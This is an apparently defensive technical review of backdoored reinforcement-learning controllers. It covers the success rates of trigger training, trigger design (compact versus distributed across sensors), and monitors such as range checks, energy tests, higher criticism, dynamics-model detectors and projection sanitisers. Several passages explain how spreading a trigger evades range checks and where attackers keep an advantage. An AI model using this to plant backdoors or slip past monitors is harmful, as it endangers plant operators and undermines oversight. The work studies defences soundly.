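The study that included the lidar car is the most detailed public record of how often attempts to train a backdoored controller succeed. Ashcraft and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the US standards institute NIST published it in May 2025. It covers three small grid worlds as well as the continuous-control task with the car.

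In LavaWorld, an agent must cross a grid to a green square while avoiding a line of lava squares. It sees a 7 × 7 patch of the grid, with three numbers for each square. The trigger either adds the large constant described earlier to every entry or multiplies every entry by a number between 10 and 24, and values that reach 256 wrap around to zero. The attacker wants the agent to step into the lava when the trigger is present. LavaWorld is the only one of the four environments where the trigger is out-of-distribution.

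Randomized LavaWorld places ten lava squares at random. The trigger is either a cross of five lava squares or an arrowhead of three. The agent has to step into one of the squares in the pattern, which is a stricter target than stepping into any lava.

In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in the first room and must walk to the matching object at the end of a corridor. The walls have random colours, and the trigger is a fixed set of colours on nine squares at the far end, on three squares in the first room, or on all twelve. The trigger is meant to make the agent choose the wrong object. The task requires memory, so the networks have a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next.

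The car is in the fourth environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium. The blocks keep a few of the lidar readings nearly constant, which Ashcraft and colleagues compare to setting those readings by hand. They varied the angles of the two blocks from model to model. Half of the models they examined most closely trained with only these two blocks, and the other half trained with two more as distractions.

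The next table gives the share of training runs that reached a 95% success rate. For the backdoor, success means producing the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present.

| Environment | Clean models that learned the task | Backdoored models that learned the backdoor | Backdoored models that learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 92.2% (415 of 450) | 53.8% (242 of 450) | 93.1% |
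| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% (496 of 496) | 13.4% (99 of 741) | 83.9% |
| Colorful Memory | 50.0% (90 of 180) | 67.2% (242 of 360) | 86.1% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% (240 of 240) | 99.6% (239 of 240) | 100% |

In the two lava environments, most backdoored models learned the ordinary task but failed to learn the backdoor. In Colorful Memory, backdoored models learned the ordinary task more often than clean ones did. Ashcraft and colleagues cannot explain this, but suggest the extra training needed for the backdoor may have helped.

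The high activation rates in the same study come mostly from selected models. The cross pattern in Randomized LavaWorld has an average activation rate of 93%, but that average includes only models with at least 90% success on both clean and triggered episodes. Colorful Memory models needed 100% success to be included. Only the car results include every model trained in the experiment. An earlier grid-world trigger by Ashcraft and Karra, in which lava squares formed a T, worked in 94 of 100 test episodes, but that figure comes from a single agent, so it doesn't show how many training attempts would fail.

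A low training success rate is a much smaller problem for a supplier who controls the training than for an attacker who can only publish a doctored simulator. The supplier can repeat the training and deliver only a model that works. At a 13.4% success rate, this takes seven or eight attempts on average, which uses computing time but leaves no trace in the delivered model. The attacker who publishes a simulator can't count on repeated attempts, because the victim may train just once.

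### Accidental firing on similar patterns

The misfires on near-trigger wall patterns, mentioned earlier, happened in Colorful Memory. Ashcraft and colleagues don't give a rate. Six colours and nine squares allow about 10 million patterns, so the exact trigger hardly ever occurs by chance. But if an agent also reacts to patterns with up to three wrong squares, 11,446 patterns set it off, and about one episode in 880 activates it by accident. An exact copy of the three-square trigger appears by chance much more often, in one episode in 216.

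Ashcraft and colleagues reduced the misfires by including clean training episodes with patterns close to the trigger. The agent then learns to respond only to closer matches, which makes the trigger less reliable for the attacker. An agent that ignores patterns with three wrong squares will also ignore a real trigger with three squares missing. The toy plant's threshold involves the same tradeoff, since a lower value tolerates lost sensors but causes more false activations. A trigger that requires a closer match can also be harder to find with a gradient search.

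### Why the four environments don't show the effect of spread

The training results don't show how much harder a more complicated trigger is to train, because too much else changes between the environments. The car's network has no memory and was trained with a different algorithm from the grid-world agents. The longest permitted training run was 5 million observations in LavaWorld and 4 billion in Colorful Memory. In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent could also reach the goal without ever seeing the trigger. Clean agents scored 23% to 25% on triggered episodes there, probably because going to the goal counted as correct when the agent hadn't seen the trigger.

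The number of changed variables does not explain the training success rates either. LavaWorld's additive trigger changes every entry and had a higher success rate than the lava patterns, which change only a few squares. The two blocks beside the car also affect only a few readings, but nearly every model learned that trigger. None of the four triggers makes small changes to many variables within their normal ranges, so the study does not test a distributed trigger as defined here.

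### A robot whose attacker controls only the camera

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker can change only part of the input. They used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers by a camera image and 36 lidar distances. The attacker places a printed patch on the floor, which changes the image but not the lidar readings. Depending on the backdoor, the patch is meant to make the robot turn, stop or drive straight on towards an obstacle.

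Three earlier attacks, developed mainly in simulation, were unreliable on the physical robot. Their activation rates ranged from 21.3% to 57.0% when the victim policy was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and from 11.9% to 46.5% with a related algorithm, TRPO. Huang and colleagues' method trains the policy on a varied family of patches instead of one fixed pattern, and its activation rate was 83.5% with PPO and 76.3% with TRPO. Without a patch, robots running backdoored PPO policies reached their goal in 85.6% to 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for the clean policy.

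Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the earlier attacks to the lidar. The same patch can appear with very different lidar readings, so the complete input never quite matches the one the policy learned. As evidence, they report that the activation rate of their own method drops from 83.5% to 43.4% when a single fixed patch replaces the varied ones. But the rate also falls to 56.7% without simulated changes in lighting, size and viewing angle, and to 51.6% when the attacker poisons randomly chosen training moments. None of these comparisons holds the lidar readings constant. The experiment shows that a backdoor can become unreliable when an attacker controls only part of the input, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from the uncontrolled sensors.

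Unlike a distributed trigger, the patch covers about 4% of the image and can change the pixels there by large amounts. Each camera pixel is a separate input variable, but an attacker can set hundreds of them at once with one sheet of paper. Controlling hundreds of separate pressure and flow sensors would require a different kind of access.

### Changing one variable or all of them

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared trigger sizes in reinforcement learning more directly in *TooBadRL*. They ranked the state variables by their influence on the policy's output, then trained backdoors whose triggers set only the most influential variable, the top half of the ranking, or every variable. Each cell in the table gives the activation rate, followed by performance without the trigger on a scale where 1 is the best observed.

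| Simulated task | One variable | Half of the variables | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging a two-part pendulum) | 99.9%, 1.00 | 99.9%, 1.00 | 99.3%, 1.00 |
| BipedalWalker (two-legged walking) | 98.1%, 0.98 | 98.2%, 0.97 | 99.7%, 0.93 |
| Pendulum (balancing upright) | 94.4%, 1.00 | 95.0%, 0.97 | 94.9%, 0.97 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 96.7%, 1.00 | 97.3%, 0.97 | 98.2%, 0.96 |

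Adding variables to a trigger that already worked barely changed the activation rate and usually lowered normal performance slightly. Li and colleagues conclude that one well-chosen variable is enough. However, they didn't shrink the change to each variable as they added more, so the larger triggers also had more total strength. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when an attacker divides the same strength among more variables.

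The differences between the table's columns are also all smaller than two gaps between the table and Li and colleagues' main results. For the one-variable attack on Acrobot, trained with the same algorithm, the activation rate is 94.8% in the main results and 99.9% in the table. For BipedalWalker, normal performance is 0.89 in the main results and 0.98 in the table.

The choice of variable had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues score results by the harmonic mean of activation rate and normal performance, which is high only when both are high. The best variable scored at least 0.97 in all four tasks, while some poorly chosen ones scored below 0.2. The value assigned to the variable also mattered, since fixing the best variable at a random valid value gave scores of only 0.16 to 0.29, and fixing it at its median gave 0.70 to 0.89.

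They also report that noise weakens the attack. At a noise strength of 0.05, the score was between 0.83 and 0.86, and at 0.10 it was near or below 0.2 in several tasks. However, this noise affected their search for the best trigger value, so the result shows how much a badly tuned trigger weakens the attack. It does not predict how well a finished backdoor would work with noisy sensors.

### Evidence from tables and time series

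Tabular data, such as loan applications, resembles a list of sensor readings more closely than images do. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), triggers changed one, two or three features, which correspond to state variables. One feature was often enough for an activation rate near 100%, so larger triggers could add little. These triggers used values 10% beyond the feature's normal range, so a range check would catch them.

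Pleiter and colleagues also tested triggers that set three features to values within their normal range. When they set each feature to its minimum, altering at most 0.4% of the training examples was enough to make the trigger work nearly 100% of the time, in all but one combination of model and data set. When they used each feature's most common value or its median, they needed to alter up to 3% in most cases. An inconspicuous value can require several times as much poisoned data. They chose the most common values for their main in-range attack and checked that no clean example contained the same combination of three.

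Features whose values cluster tightly also made better triggers than features spread evenly over their range, which fits the theoretical result that shifts along low-variance directions are the most effective. The share of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack could differ by a factor of 20 or more between features. This difference nearly disappeared once the attacker could poison 3% of the data, because even the weakest feature then reached an attack success rate of almost 100% in all but one case.

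*CatBack* (2025) includes a comparison attack that sets a fixed share of the features to random values within their valid ranges. The paper states the share as 0.08%, but its own calculation, 64 changed pixels out of 784, gives about 8%. On three data sets, covering forest types, credit cards and particle physics, this attack and all the others tested had activation rates near 100%. The paper treats these as the easiest settings to attack. Because every attack succeeded, these results don't show whether spreading the trigger helps or hurts the attacker.

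The closest test of spread is the forecasting backdoor by Xiang and colleagues. They fixed the trigger's total length at 28 time steps and divided it among the variables, so each variable carried 14 steps when there were two and only four when there were seven. The attack worked best with two variables, slightly less well with one, and progressively worse with more than two. They attribute the decline to the shorter piece of trigger left in each variable. To keep the triggers in range, they also penalized values outside the historical minimum and maximum during training.

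This result suggests that dividing a fixed time budget among too many variables can weaken a backdoor. Each variable can still move by as much as before, but for fewer steps. A distributed trigger, however, divides the size of the deviation rather than its duration. The toy plant's arithmetic also doesn't show how a forecasting model combines short fragments.

None of these studies varies the number of variables that share the deviation while keeping the task, network, training data and Mahalanobis length fixed. The disadvantages of spreading a trigger, as calculated for the toy plant, are therefore predictions that no published experiment has tested.

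### Whether unreliable backdoors are harder to detect

An attacker who needs only one success might accept a low activation rate if it made the backdoor harder to find. TrojAI's testers checked whether it does, using language models that the programme had rejected because their backdoors fired too rarely. They ran existing detectors on these models and on clean ones, then compared the results with the detectors' original scores.

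Less reliable backdoors were only slightly harder to detect in a round on question answering. The original backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions, on a 0-to-1 scale that measures how closely the answers match the attacker's. The less reliable models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. Across all detectors submitted by March 2024, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. Detectors that had done well on the original models did not lose noticeably more than the others.

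In a later round with larger language models, every trigger had an activation rate above 95% in the original models and below 95% in 12 less reliable ones. Four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the original models, but their results on the less reliable ones varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. A few misjudged cases can change an AUC considerably when there are only 12 backdoored models, but perfect scores on reliable backdoors did not guarantee good results on weaker ones.

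These backdoors were unreliable because the models had learned them poorly, so they may leave a fainter trace in the models' weights. In the toy plant, by contrast, the policy has learned the backdoor fully, and the activation rate falls to 56% because 30 sensors don't deliver their part of the trigger. The network is the same whether the attacker controls 70 sensors or 100, so a detector that examines only its weights would give it the same score.

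## Monitors that test the incoming sensor values

A monitor that tests the incoming readings needs no access to the network, but it can detect only the part of the trigger that appears in them. How well it detects triggers depends on how it combines the sensors. We can compare monitors fairly in the toy plant with 100 independent sensors by giving every trigger a Mahalanobis length of 7. The attacker can put this whole length into one sensor or divide it equally among ten or all 100.

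### Range checks and energy tests

Write zᵢ for the standardised deviation of sensor i. A range check raises an alarm when the largest deviation is too big:

M = max |zᵢ|

The usual limits of three standard deviations cause too many false alarms with 100 sensors, because at least one sensor would cross its limit in 24% of clean readings. The operator has to widen every limit to 3.89 standard deviations to hold the overall false-alarm rate at 1%.

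An energy test adds up the squares instead:

E = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

In clean operation, E has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 100 sensors, E exceeds 135.8 for 1% of clean readings. A trigger with squared length λ raises the mean of E by λ, here 49, regardless of how the attacker spreads it across the sensors. The table gives the share of triggered readings that each test detects at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column is for a matched filter, which can be used only if the trigger's direction is known.

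| Sensors that carry the trigger | Shift in each | Range check | Energy test | Matched filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 99.9% | 74% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 39% | 74% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 7% | 74% | over 99.99% |

Spreading the trigger across many sensor variables defeats the range check but does not affect the energy test. The energy test still misses about a quarter of the triggers because it adds up noise from 100 directions, when the trigger lies in only one.

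No monitor can guarantee a higher detection rate than the energy test at the same false-alarm rate without knowing something about the trigger's direction. *Global Testing under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) discusses the analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard test for whether any of many effects is real, which reduces to the energy test when the noise levels are known. Of all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the energy test has the highest minimum detection rate over all deviations of a given length or more. A monitor that exceeds the energy test's 74% detection rate on some triggers of length 7 must therefore catch fewer than 74% of others.

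The attacker's remaining advantage grows as the operator demands fewer false alarms. If the operator allows only one false alarm per million readings, or about one every 28 hours at ten readings a second, the energy test catches about 5% of triggered readings. A backdoor that misfires at the same rate still responds to 98.8% of them, because the policy has learned the trigger's direction.

An operator can run both tests and divide the false-alarm allowance between them. With a 0.5% allowance for each, the pair catches at least 99.8% of one-sensor triggers and at least 66% of those spread over all 100 sensors. This lowers detection of distributed triggers by up to eight percentage points, but removes most of the energy test's weakness against compact ones.

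### Higher criticism

A third statistic tests whether too many sensors are slightly unusual, even if none is alarming by itself. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) recounts the example the statistician John Tukey used to introduce it. A scientist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. Tukey's score is the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the standard error, which gives −0.43 here. He suggested treating a score of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect in at least one test.

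Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels and keeps the largest score. For each sensor, the monitor calculates a p-value, the probability that clean noise would produce a deviation at least as large. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍d₎, and computes

HC = max over i of √d (i/d − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Here i/d is the share of sensors with p-values no larger than p₍ᵢ₎, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin usually search only the smaller half of the p-values.

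When the trigger shifts all 100 sensors by 0.7, an average of about 10.8 pass the 5% level instead of five, for a score of about 2.6. To judge this score, the operator needs to know how high it gets in clean data. For 1,000 tests and a 1% false-alarm rate, Donoho and Jin obtained a critical value of 3.95 by simulation, and it hardly changed with more tests. If the operator uses 3.95 as an approximation for 100 sensors, the score at the 5% level would exceed it in about 19% of triggered readings. Searching other levels would catch somewhat more, but the energy test is better suited to this trigger.

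The critical value of 3.95 is for a modified version of the score that ignores p-values below 1/d, because the smallest p-values make the original score erratic. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the original version has a critical value of about 10. A single sensor reaches that score once its p-value falls below about 0.01/d, which is almost exactly the range check's limit, so at this false-alarm rate the original works much like a range check. In the modified version, a single sensor can add only about 1 to the score however far it deviates, so an operator would also need a range check.

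### How the best test depends on the number of changed sensors

Arias-Castro and colleagues worked out which test is best when S of p possible effects are real. They write S = p^(1−α), so α = 0 means every effect is real and α = 1 means only one is. For a monitor, p is the number of sensors and S is the number that carry the trigger.

| α | Changed sensors out of 100 | Changed sensors out of 10,000 | Essentially optimal tests |
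|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 10,000 | Energy test |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | about 3 to 10 | 10 to 100 | Higher criticism |
| 3/4 to 1 | 1 to about 3 | 1 to 10 | Higher criticism and range check |

If the trigger shifts each of the S sensors by A standard deviations, its squared length is A²S. As p grows, the energy test's errors go to zero if A²S/√p grows without limit. If that ratio instead goes to zero and α is at most 1/2, every test becomes no better than guessing. The energy test is "essentially" optimal because no other test can detect triggers of a smaller order of magnitude.

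Above α = 1/2, the energy test loses this status because it still needs A to grow as a power of p, while higher criticism and the range check need only A = √(2r log p) for a large enough constant r. Higher criticism needs r above α − 1/2 when α is between 1/2 and 3/4, and the range check needs r above (1 − √(1 − α))², which is larger. With 40 changed sensors out of 10,000 (α = 0.6), these limits correspond to shifts of about 1.36 and 1.58 standard deviations. Between the two limits, the sensor with the largest deviation is usually one the attacker didn't change, so checking only the most extreme readings doesn't reveal the attack.

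The theorem describes what happens as p grows without limit, and 100 sensors are too few for it to rank the tests reliably. To detect a change in a single sensor, the energy test needs a shift of the order of p^(1/4), and the range check needs a shift of the order of √(2 log p). These are 10 and 4.3 for 10,000 sensors, but 3.2 and 3.0 for 100 sensors. Direct calculations like those in the first table are a better guide at that size.

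Arias-Castro and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 and 100,000 effects. The energy test clearly outperformed the range check once √p of the p effects were real, and higher criticism stayed competitive at every level of sparsity they tried.

The theorem also assumes normal noise, but *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) showed that higher criticism works in a range of non-normal cases too, and *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended its optimality to a much wider class of distributions. If the noise is correlated, the monitor first has to transform the readings to make the noise independent, a step called whitening, and the effects must be only weakly correlated in the transformed data. For correlated designs, the proofs that the tests succeed also assume random positions and signs, because certain combinations of signs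 can make the effects cancel. An attacker chooses the signs deliberately, so this assumption may not hold in an attack.

The correlated toy plant shows how much the signs matter. Every pair of sensors has a correlation of 0.1, and the trigger again moves every sensor by 0.7. The plain energy test still adds up the squared standardised deviations. The whitened version adds up the squares after whitening, which gives the squared Mahalanobis length of the reading. Both tests have a 1% false-alarm rate in the table.

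| Trigger in the correlated plant | Plain energy test | Whitened energy test | Matched filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 sensors up | 30% | 2% | 42% |
| 50 up and 50 down | 21% | 82% | over 99.99% |

Whitening shrinks deviations that resemble the common drift and enlarges those that don't. Most sign patterns don't resemble the drift, so the whitened test is usually the better choice. A uniform shift does resemble it, so whitening shrinks that trigger, but it is also the trigger a policy can respond to least reliably.

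The energy test is the natural default for distributed triggers, with a range check added for compact ones. Higher criticism becomes useful in plants with thousands of sensors, where an attacker might change a few dozen.

### More sensors and more readings

The energy test weakens as the plant gets larger. In units of its own clean standard deviation, E shifts by

λ / √(2d)

For a trigger of length 7, this ratio is 49/√200, or about 3.5, with 100 variables. With 10,000 variables it falls to 49/√20,000, or about 0.35, and the test detects only about 2.4% of triggered readings at a 1% false-alarm rate. The added variables don't weaken the trigger's effect on the policy, because the policy's readout depends on the trigger's length and not on the number of other directions.

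A monitor can recover the loss by averaging readings over time. If the trigger stays on for ten readings with independent noise, averaging them leaves the trigger unchanged and cuts the noise variance to a tenth. The trigger's squared length relative to the noise rises from 49 to 490, and with 10,000 variables the energy shift grows tenfold, back to 3.5. The monitor has to average the readings before squaring them. Adding up ten separate energy scores multiplies the shift by only √10, or about 3.2, because squaring discards the signs that the readings have in common.

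Real noise often lasts longer than one reading. A temperature that is slightly high now will probably still be slightly high a tenth of a second later, so the next reading adds little new information. The next table assumes that the correlation between two readings falls by the same factor for each step between them, and that the trigger stays on for all ten readings.

| Correlation between successive readings | Gain from averaging ten | Energy shift with 100 variables | Energy shift with 10,000 variables |
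|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

At a correlation of 0.9, ten readings give little more information than one. The operator could wait for more readings, but the backdoor would control the plant in the meantime.

Averaging hides brief triggers from a monitor, just as smoothing weakens them for a policy. If the trigger appears in only one of ten independent readings, the energy shift with 100 variables drops from 3.5 to 0.35. A monitor therefore needs to test single readings as well as averages. CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, keeps a running total of deviations from a target and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit, so users don't have to choose one averaging period. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes later methods that extend this approach to many data streams and combine tests for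 changes in a few streams with tests for changes in many.

A monitor needs only a few readings to expose an attacker who must keep control of a plant with a hundred fast, independent sensors. The attacker still has the advantage when a single bad action achieves the attacker's goal, when the plant has thousands of variables, or when the noise changes slowly.

### Predicting the next state

A monitor can also use the fact that slowly changing noise is predictable. Suppose successive readings in the 100-sensor plant have a correlation of 0.9. The best prediction of the next deviation is then 0.9 times the current one, and the prediction error has a standard deviation 0.44 times that of the deviations. A trigger that appears suddenly shifts an energy test on the prediction errors by about 18 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 for a test on the readings.

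However, the shift drops to about 0.2 right after the first triggered reading. From then on, the monitor's input already contains the trigger, so it predicts that most of the trigger will continue. A trigger that built up slowly would also produce only small shifts, because no single step would contain a large jump.

A dynamics model, usually a neural network, predicts a real plant's next state from its current state and the controller's action. Danesh and Fern (2021) used prediction errors to detect when a simulated environment no longer behaved as it did in training (*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*). Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to backdoors and, to their knowledge, were the first to do so (*Recover Triggered States*).

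Chen and colleagues run the backdoored controller in a clean environment, record 50,000 transitions, and train the dynamics model on them. During operation, the defence compares each incoming state with the model's prediction. If the Euclidean distance between them exceeds a threshold, the defence passes the predicted state to the controller instead. The next prediction starts from an estimate without the trigger, which prevents the detection signal from fading. However, prediction errors accumulate when several states in a row need replacing.

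To limit this, they trained a second version of the model to predict states that would also lead the controller to take the right action. They tested both versions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with controllers from two stages of training. The attack distorted either one state or two consecutive states in every twenty. The table gives average scores.

| Controller's training | Distorted states in every 20 | No attack | Attack, no defence | Model trained on states | Model trained on states and actions |
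|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 steps | 1 | 1,523 | 1,247 | 1,526 | 1,516 |
| 800,000 steps | 1 | 2,994 | 998 | 2,214 | 3,113 |
| 500,000 steps | 2 | 1,523 | 112 | 113 | 1,341 |
| 800,000 steps | 2 | 2,994 | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |

Against two consecutive distorted states, the model trained only on states gave little or no protection, while the other preserved about 95% of normal performance on average, despite predicting states less accurately. For the controller trained for longer, the average distance between predicted and true states rose from 0.41 to 0.63, while the distance between the resulting actions fell from 0.70 to 0.39. The closer match in actions helps the controller recover, but the less accurate state predictions increase the background error that a small trigger has to exceed before the monitor can detect it.

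The scores show that the defence can rescue a controller, but not how small a trigger it can detect. Chen and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates and don't vary the size or spread of the trigger. They say the model's prediction error stays within a distance of 4. Hopper's state has 11 variables, so a trigger that moved each of them by 1.2 units would also shift the state by a distance of about 4. If the operator set the detection threshold at 4 to avoid false alarms, the monitor could miss this trigger. The distance also treats all variables alike, although a change of one unit may be routine for a joint's speed and extreme for its angle.

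A study of ordinary faults suggests that spread-out prediction errors are a practical problem. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) predicted 16 steps ahead and averaged the absolute errors over the variables. This average peaked clearly when they hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick. But global changes, such as stronger gravity, often produced small errors in many variables at once, and some changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average. They suggest monitoring individual variables or groups of variables instead. Results from the toy plant support this if a few variables carry most of the error, but not if the error is spread evenly, in which case standardising and squaring the errors would work better. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World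 Model Feedback* (2026) still uses a plain average over all state variables.

Aljaafari and colleagues built a detector that uses no dynamics model. Over a recent window, it computes each variable's mean and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the earlier ones. It scores each variable separately and averages the scores. They report accuracy about five percentage points above strong earlier detectors. But because the detector never examines variables jointly, it would miss much of the evidence when a trigger breaks a correlation between variables while leaving each one looking normal.

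*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of detectors. It tests 15 of them on corrupted observations, faulty actuators and altered dynamics, using six simulated environments with ten separately trained controllers in each. The recommended detector predicts the next state and measures the prediction error using a covariance matrix estimated from clean data, much like a whitened energy test. It then compares the result with what is normal at that point in an episode and averages the scores over the last 20 steps.

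Their main detector, which also predicts backwards in time, had an AUC of 0.958, and the simpler recommended version was not significantly different. In tests at medium severity, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the AUC by 0.040, more than any other component they measured. Because the detector averages scores rather than prediction errors, it gets only part of the possible gain against a constant deviation, by the toy plant's arithmetic. When set to catch 95% of anomalous steps, it flagged 12.8% of clean ones. At ten readings a second, that would be more than one false alarm a second.

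Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers usually test such monitors. Prediction errors tend to rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can score well on a comparison of late anomalous steps with early clean ones just because its errors grow over time. When tested this way on entirely clean episodes, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find anomalies. In an earlier benchmark, one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when anomalous steps were compared with clean steps from the same point in an episode. Chen and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because they measure the controller's score rather than the detector's.

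None of the anomalies in this comparison was a backdoor trigger. The step-by-step monitor by Guo and Huang was tested on real backdoors, but it evaluates states together with actions, and the triggers were small patches of pixels or another agent's moves.

Falsified sensor signals may violate the plant's physics, but some triggers leave no inconsistency for a dynamics model to find. When an attacker changes the surroundings instead, as with two vehicles driving beside the lidar car, the readings are true and each state can follow predictably from the one before. Mittag and colleagues describe the same problem for a controller pushed into unfamiliar states where every transition remains predictable. To address it, they tried a monitor that measures the Mahalanobis distance of each state and action from clean data, but adding it to their main detector had no discernible benefit on the anomalies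 they tested.

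## Removing unusual directions from the input

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator still has to decide what the controller should do next. A sanitiser avoids that decision by altering every state, whether or not anything looks wrong. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a sanitiser that several later studies have tested. It is meant for users who can't retrain the policy but can run it for a while where no attacker can interfere.

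### How the projection works

The user first runs the policy in the clean environment and records n states, ideally one per episode so that they are independent. When Bharti and colleagues took correlated states instead, they needed about twice as many. The user then estimates the covariance matrix of these states and calculates its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions in state space, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the clean data along it. The user keeps the d directions with the largest variance, which span the safe subspace, and discards the rest.

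If u₁ to u_d are the kept eigenvectors, each of length 1, and μ is the average clean state, the policy receives

μ + (u₁·(s − μ))u₁ + … + (u_d·(s − μ))u_d

instead of s. This is the point in the safe subspace closest to the true reading. The network itself stays as it was, so the method also works on a sealed controller, provided the user can get between the sensors and the policy.

A small example shows which triggers this removes. Two pipes feed a tank that stays at a constant level, with a flow meter on each inlet and a third on the outlet. The two inflows vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 l/min, and the outflow equals their sum. Each meter adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 l/min. The covariance matrix then has these eigenvectors (before scaling to length 1):

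| Direction (inlet A, inlet B, outlet) | What it means | Clean variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | Both inflows rise and the outflow follows | 3.01 |
| (1, −1, 0) | One inflow replaces the other | 1.01 |
| (1, 1, −1) | Inflows and outflow disagree | 0.01 |

The user keeps the two directions with large variance. The projection then adjusts any set of readings until the flows balance. The next table shows the projection's effect on three triggers, all of which keep every meter well inside its normal range.

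| Change in the readings (l/min) | Change that reaches the policy | Share of the trigger's length outside the safe subspace |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.6, +0.6, −0.6) | (0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| (+0.6, +0.6, +1.2) | (+0.6, +0.6, +1.2) | 0% |
| (0, 0, +0.6) | (+0.2, +0.2, +0.4) | 58% |

The first two triggers both change every sensor, but the projection removes the one that breaks the balance and leaves the balanced one unchanged. It removes only part of the compact trigger and spreads the rest over all three meters. Whether the defence works therefore depends on the trigger's direction relative to the clean data, not on how many variables the trigger changes.

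The balanced trigger is also much harder for a policy to detect. Its Mahalanobis length is 0.85, compared with 10.4 for the trigger that breaks the balance, so the activation rate of a policy without memory could exceed its false activation rate by at most 33 points. Projection forces the attacker to use the directions where clean data vary most.

That protection weakens as the user keeps more directions. Suppose the safe subspace has 20 dimensions and the trigger shifts the state by one standard deviation along each of them. The trigger's length is then √20, or about 4.5, which allows a gap of up to 97 points if the data are normally distributed. If the attacker chooses the signs of these shifts well, each sensor typically moves by no more than about one standard deviation. Such a trigger would pass both the projection and a range check, and a policy could respond to it fairly reliably.

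### What the guarantee covers

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the sanitised policy can lose under attack. They assume that the trigger is additive and lies entirely in the discarded directions. The attacker may change the trigger within those directions at every step, depending on everything that has happened so far. They also assume that the backdoored policy is optimal on clean states and that its action probabilities change by a total of at most L across all actions when the state changes by one unit.

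If V* is the best achievable return and V is the return of the sanitised policy under attack, then with high probability

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Here D is the number of state variables, the λs are the variances along the discarded directions, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay.

The proof splits the loss into three parts. One comes from projecting clean states, which removes genuine variation. The square root in the formula is the typical size of the removed part, and multiplying by L converts it into a change in the policy's actions. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the changes accumulate over an episode, and the other because a single wrong action can lose up to all the remaining return.

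Another part is the harm done by the trigger itself, which is zero when the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. Projection is linear, so projecting a state with the trigger added gives the projected state plus the projected trigger, and the projected trigger is zero.

The last part, ε, arises because the user estimates the safe subspace from a limited number of clean states. To keep it below a chosen value, the user needs

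n ≥ C d B² L² K⁴ ‖Σ‖² (D + log(2/p)) / (g² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where C is a constant, p is the probability that the guarantee fails, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and K measures how heavy the tails of the clean data are. B limits the average size of the triggered states. It matters because an estimated subspace is always slightly tilted, and a tilt of one degree can let through about 1.7% of the trigger's length. The gap g is the difference between the smallest kept variance and the largest discarded one. When the two are almost equal, sampling noise can easily swap a kept direction for a discarded one. The headline version of the result, in which Bharti and colleagues give the sample size as proportional to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), leaves out d, g and the other constants.

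The bound is often too loose to be useful. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), and the bound is only informative below that value. With γ = 0.99 the maximum return is 100 and the multiplier 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so L times the square root has to be below 0.01. But L can't be small if the backdoor works, because switching the policy completely from one action to another changes the action probabilities by 2 in total, which requires L to be at least 2/ℓ for a trigger of length ℓ. The bound is therefore informative only if the trigger is more than 200 times as long as the typical discarded part of a clean state. In the flow example that is 20 l/min, far outside any meter's normal range. The projection still erases the unbalanced trigger there, but the bound doesn't rule out that removing clean variation ruins the controller.

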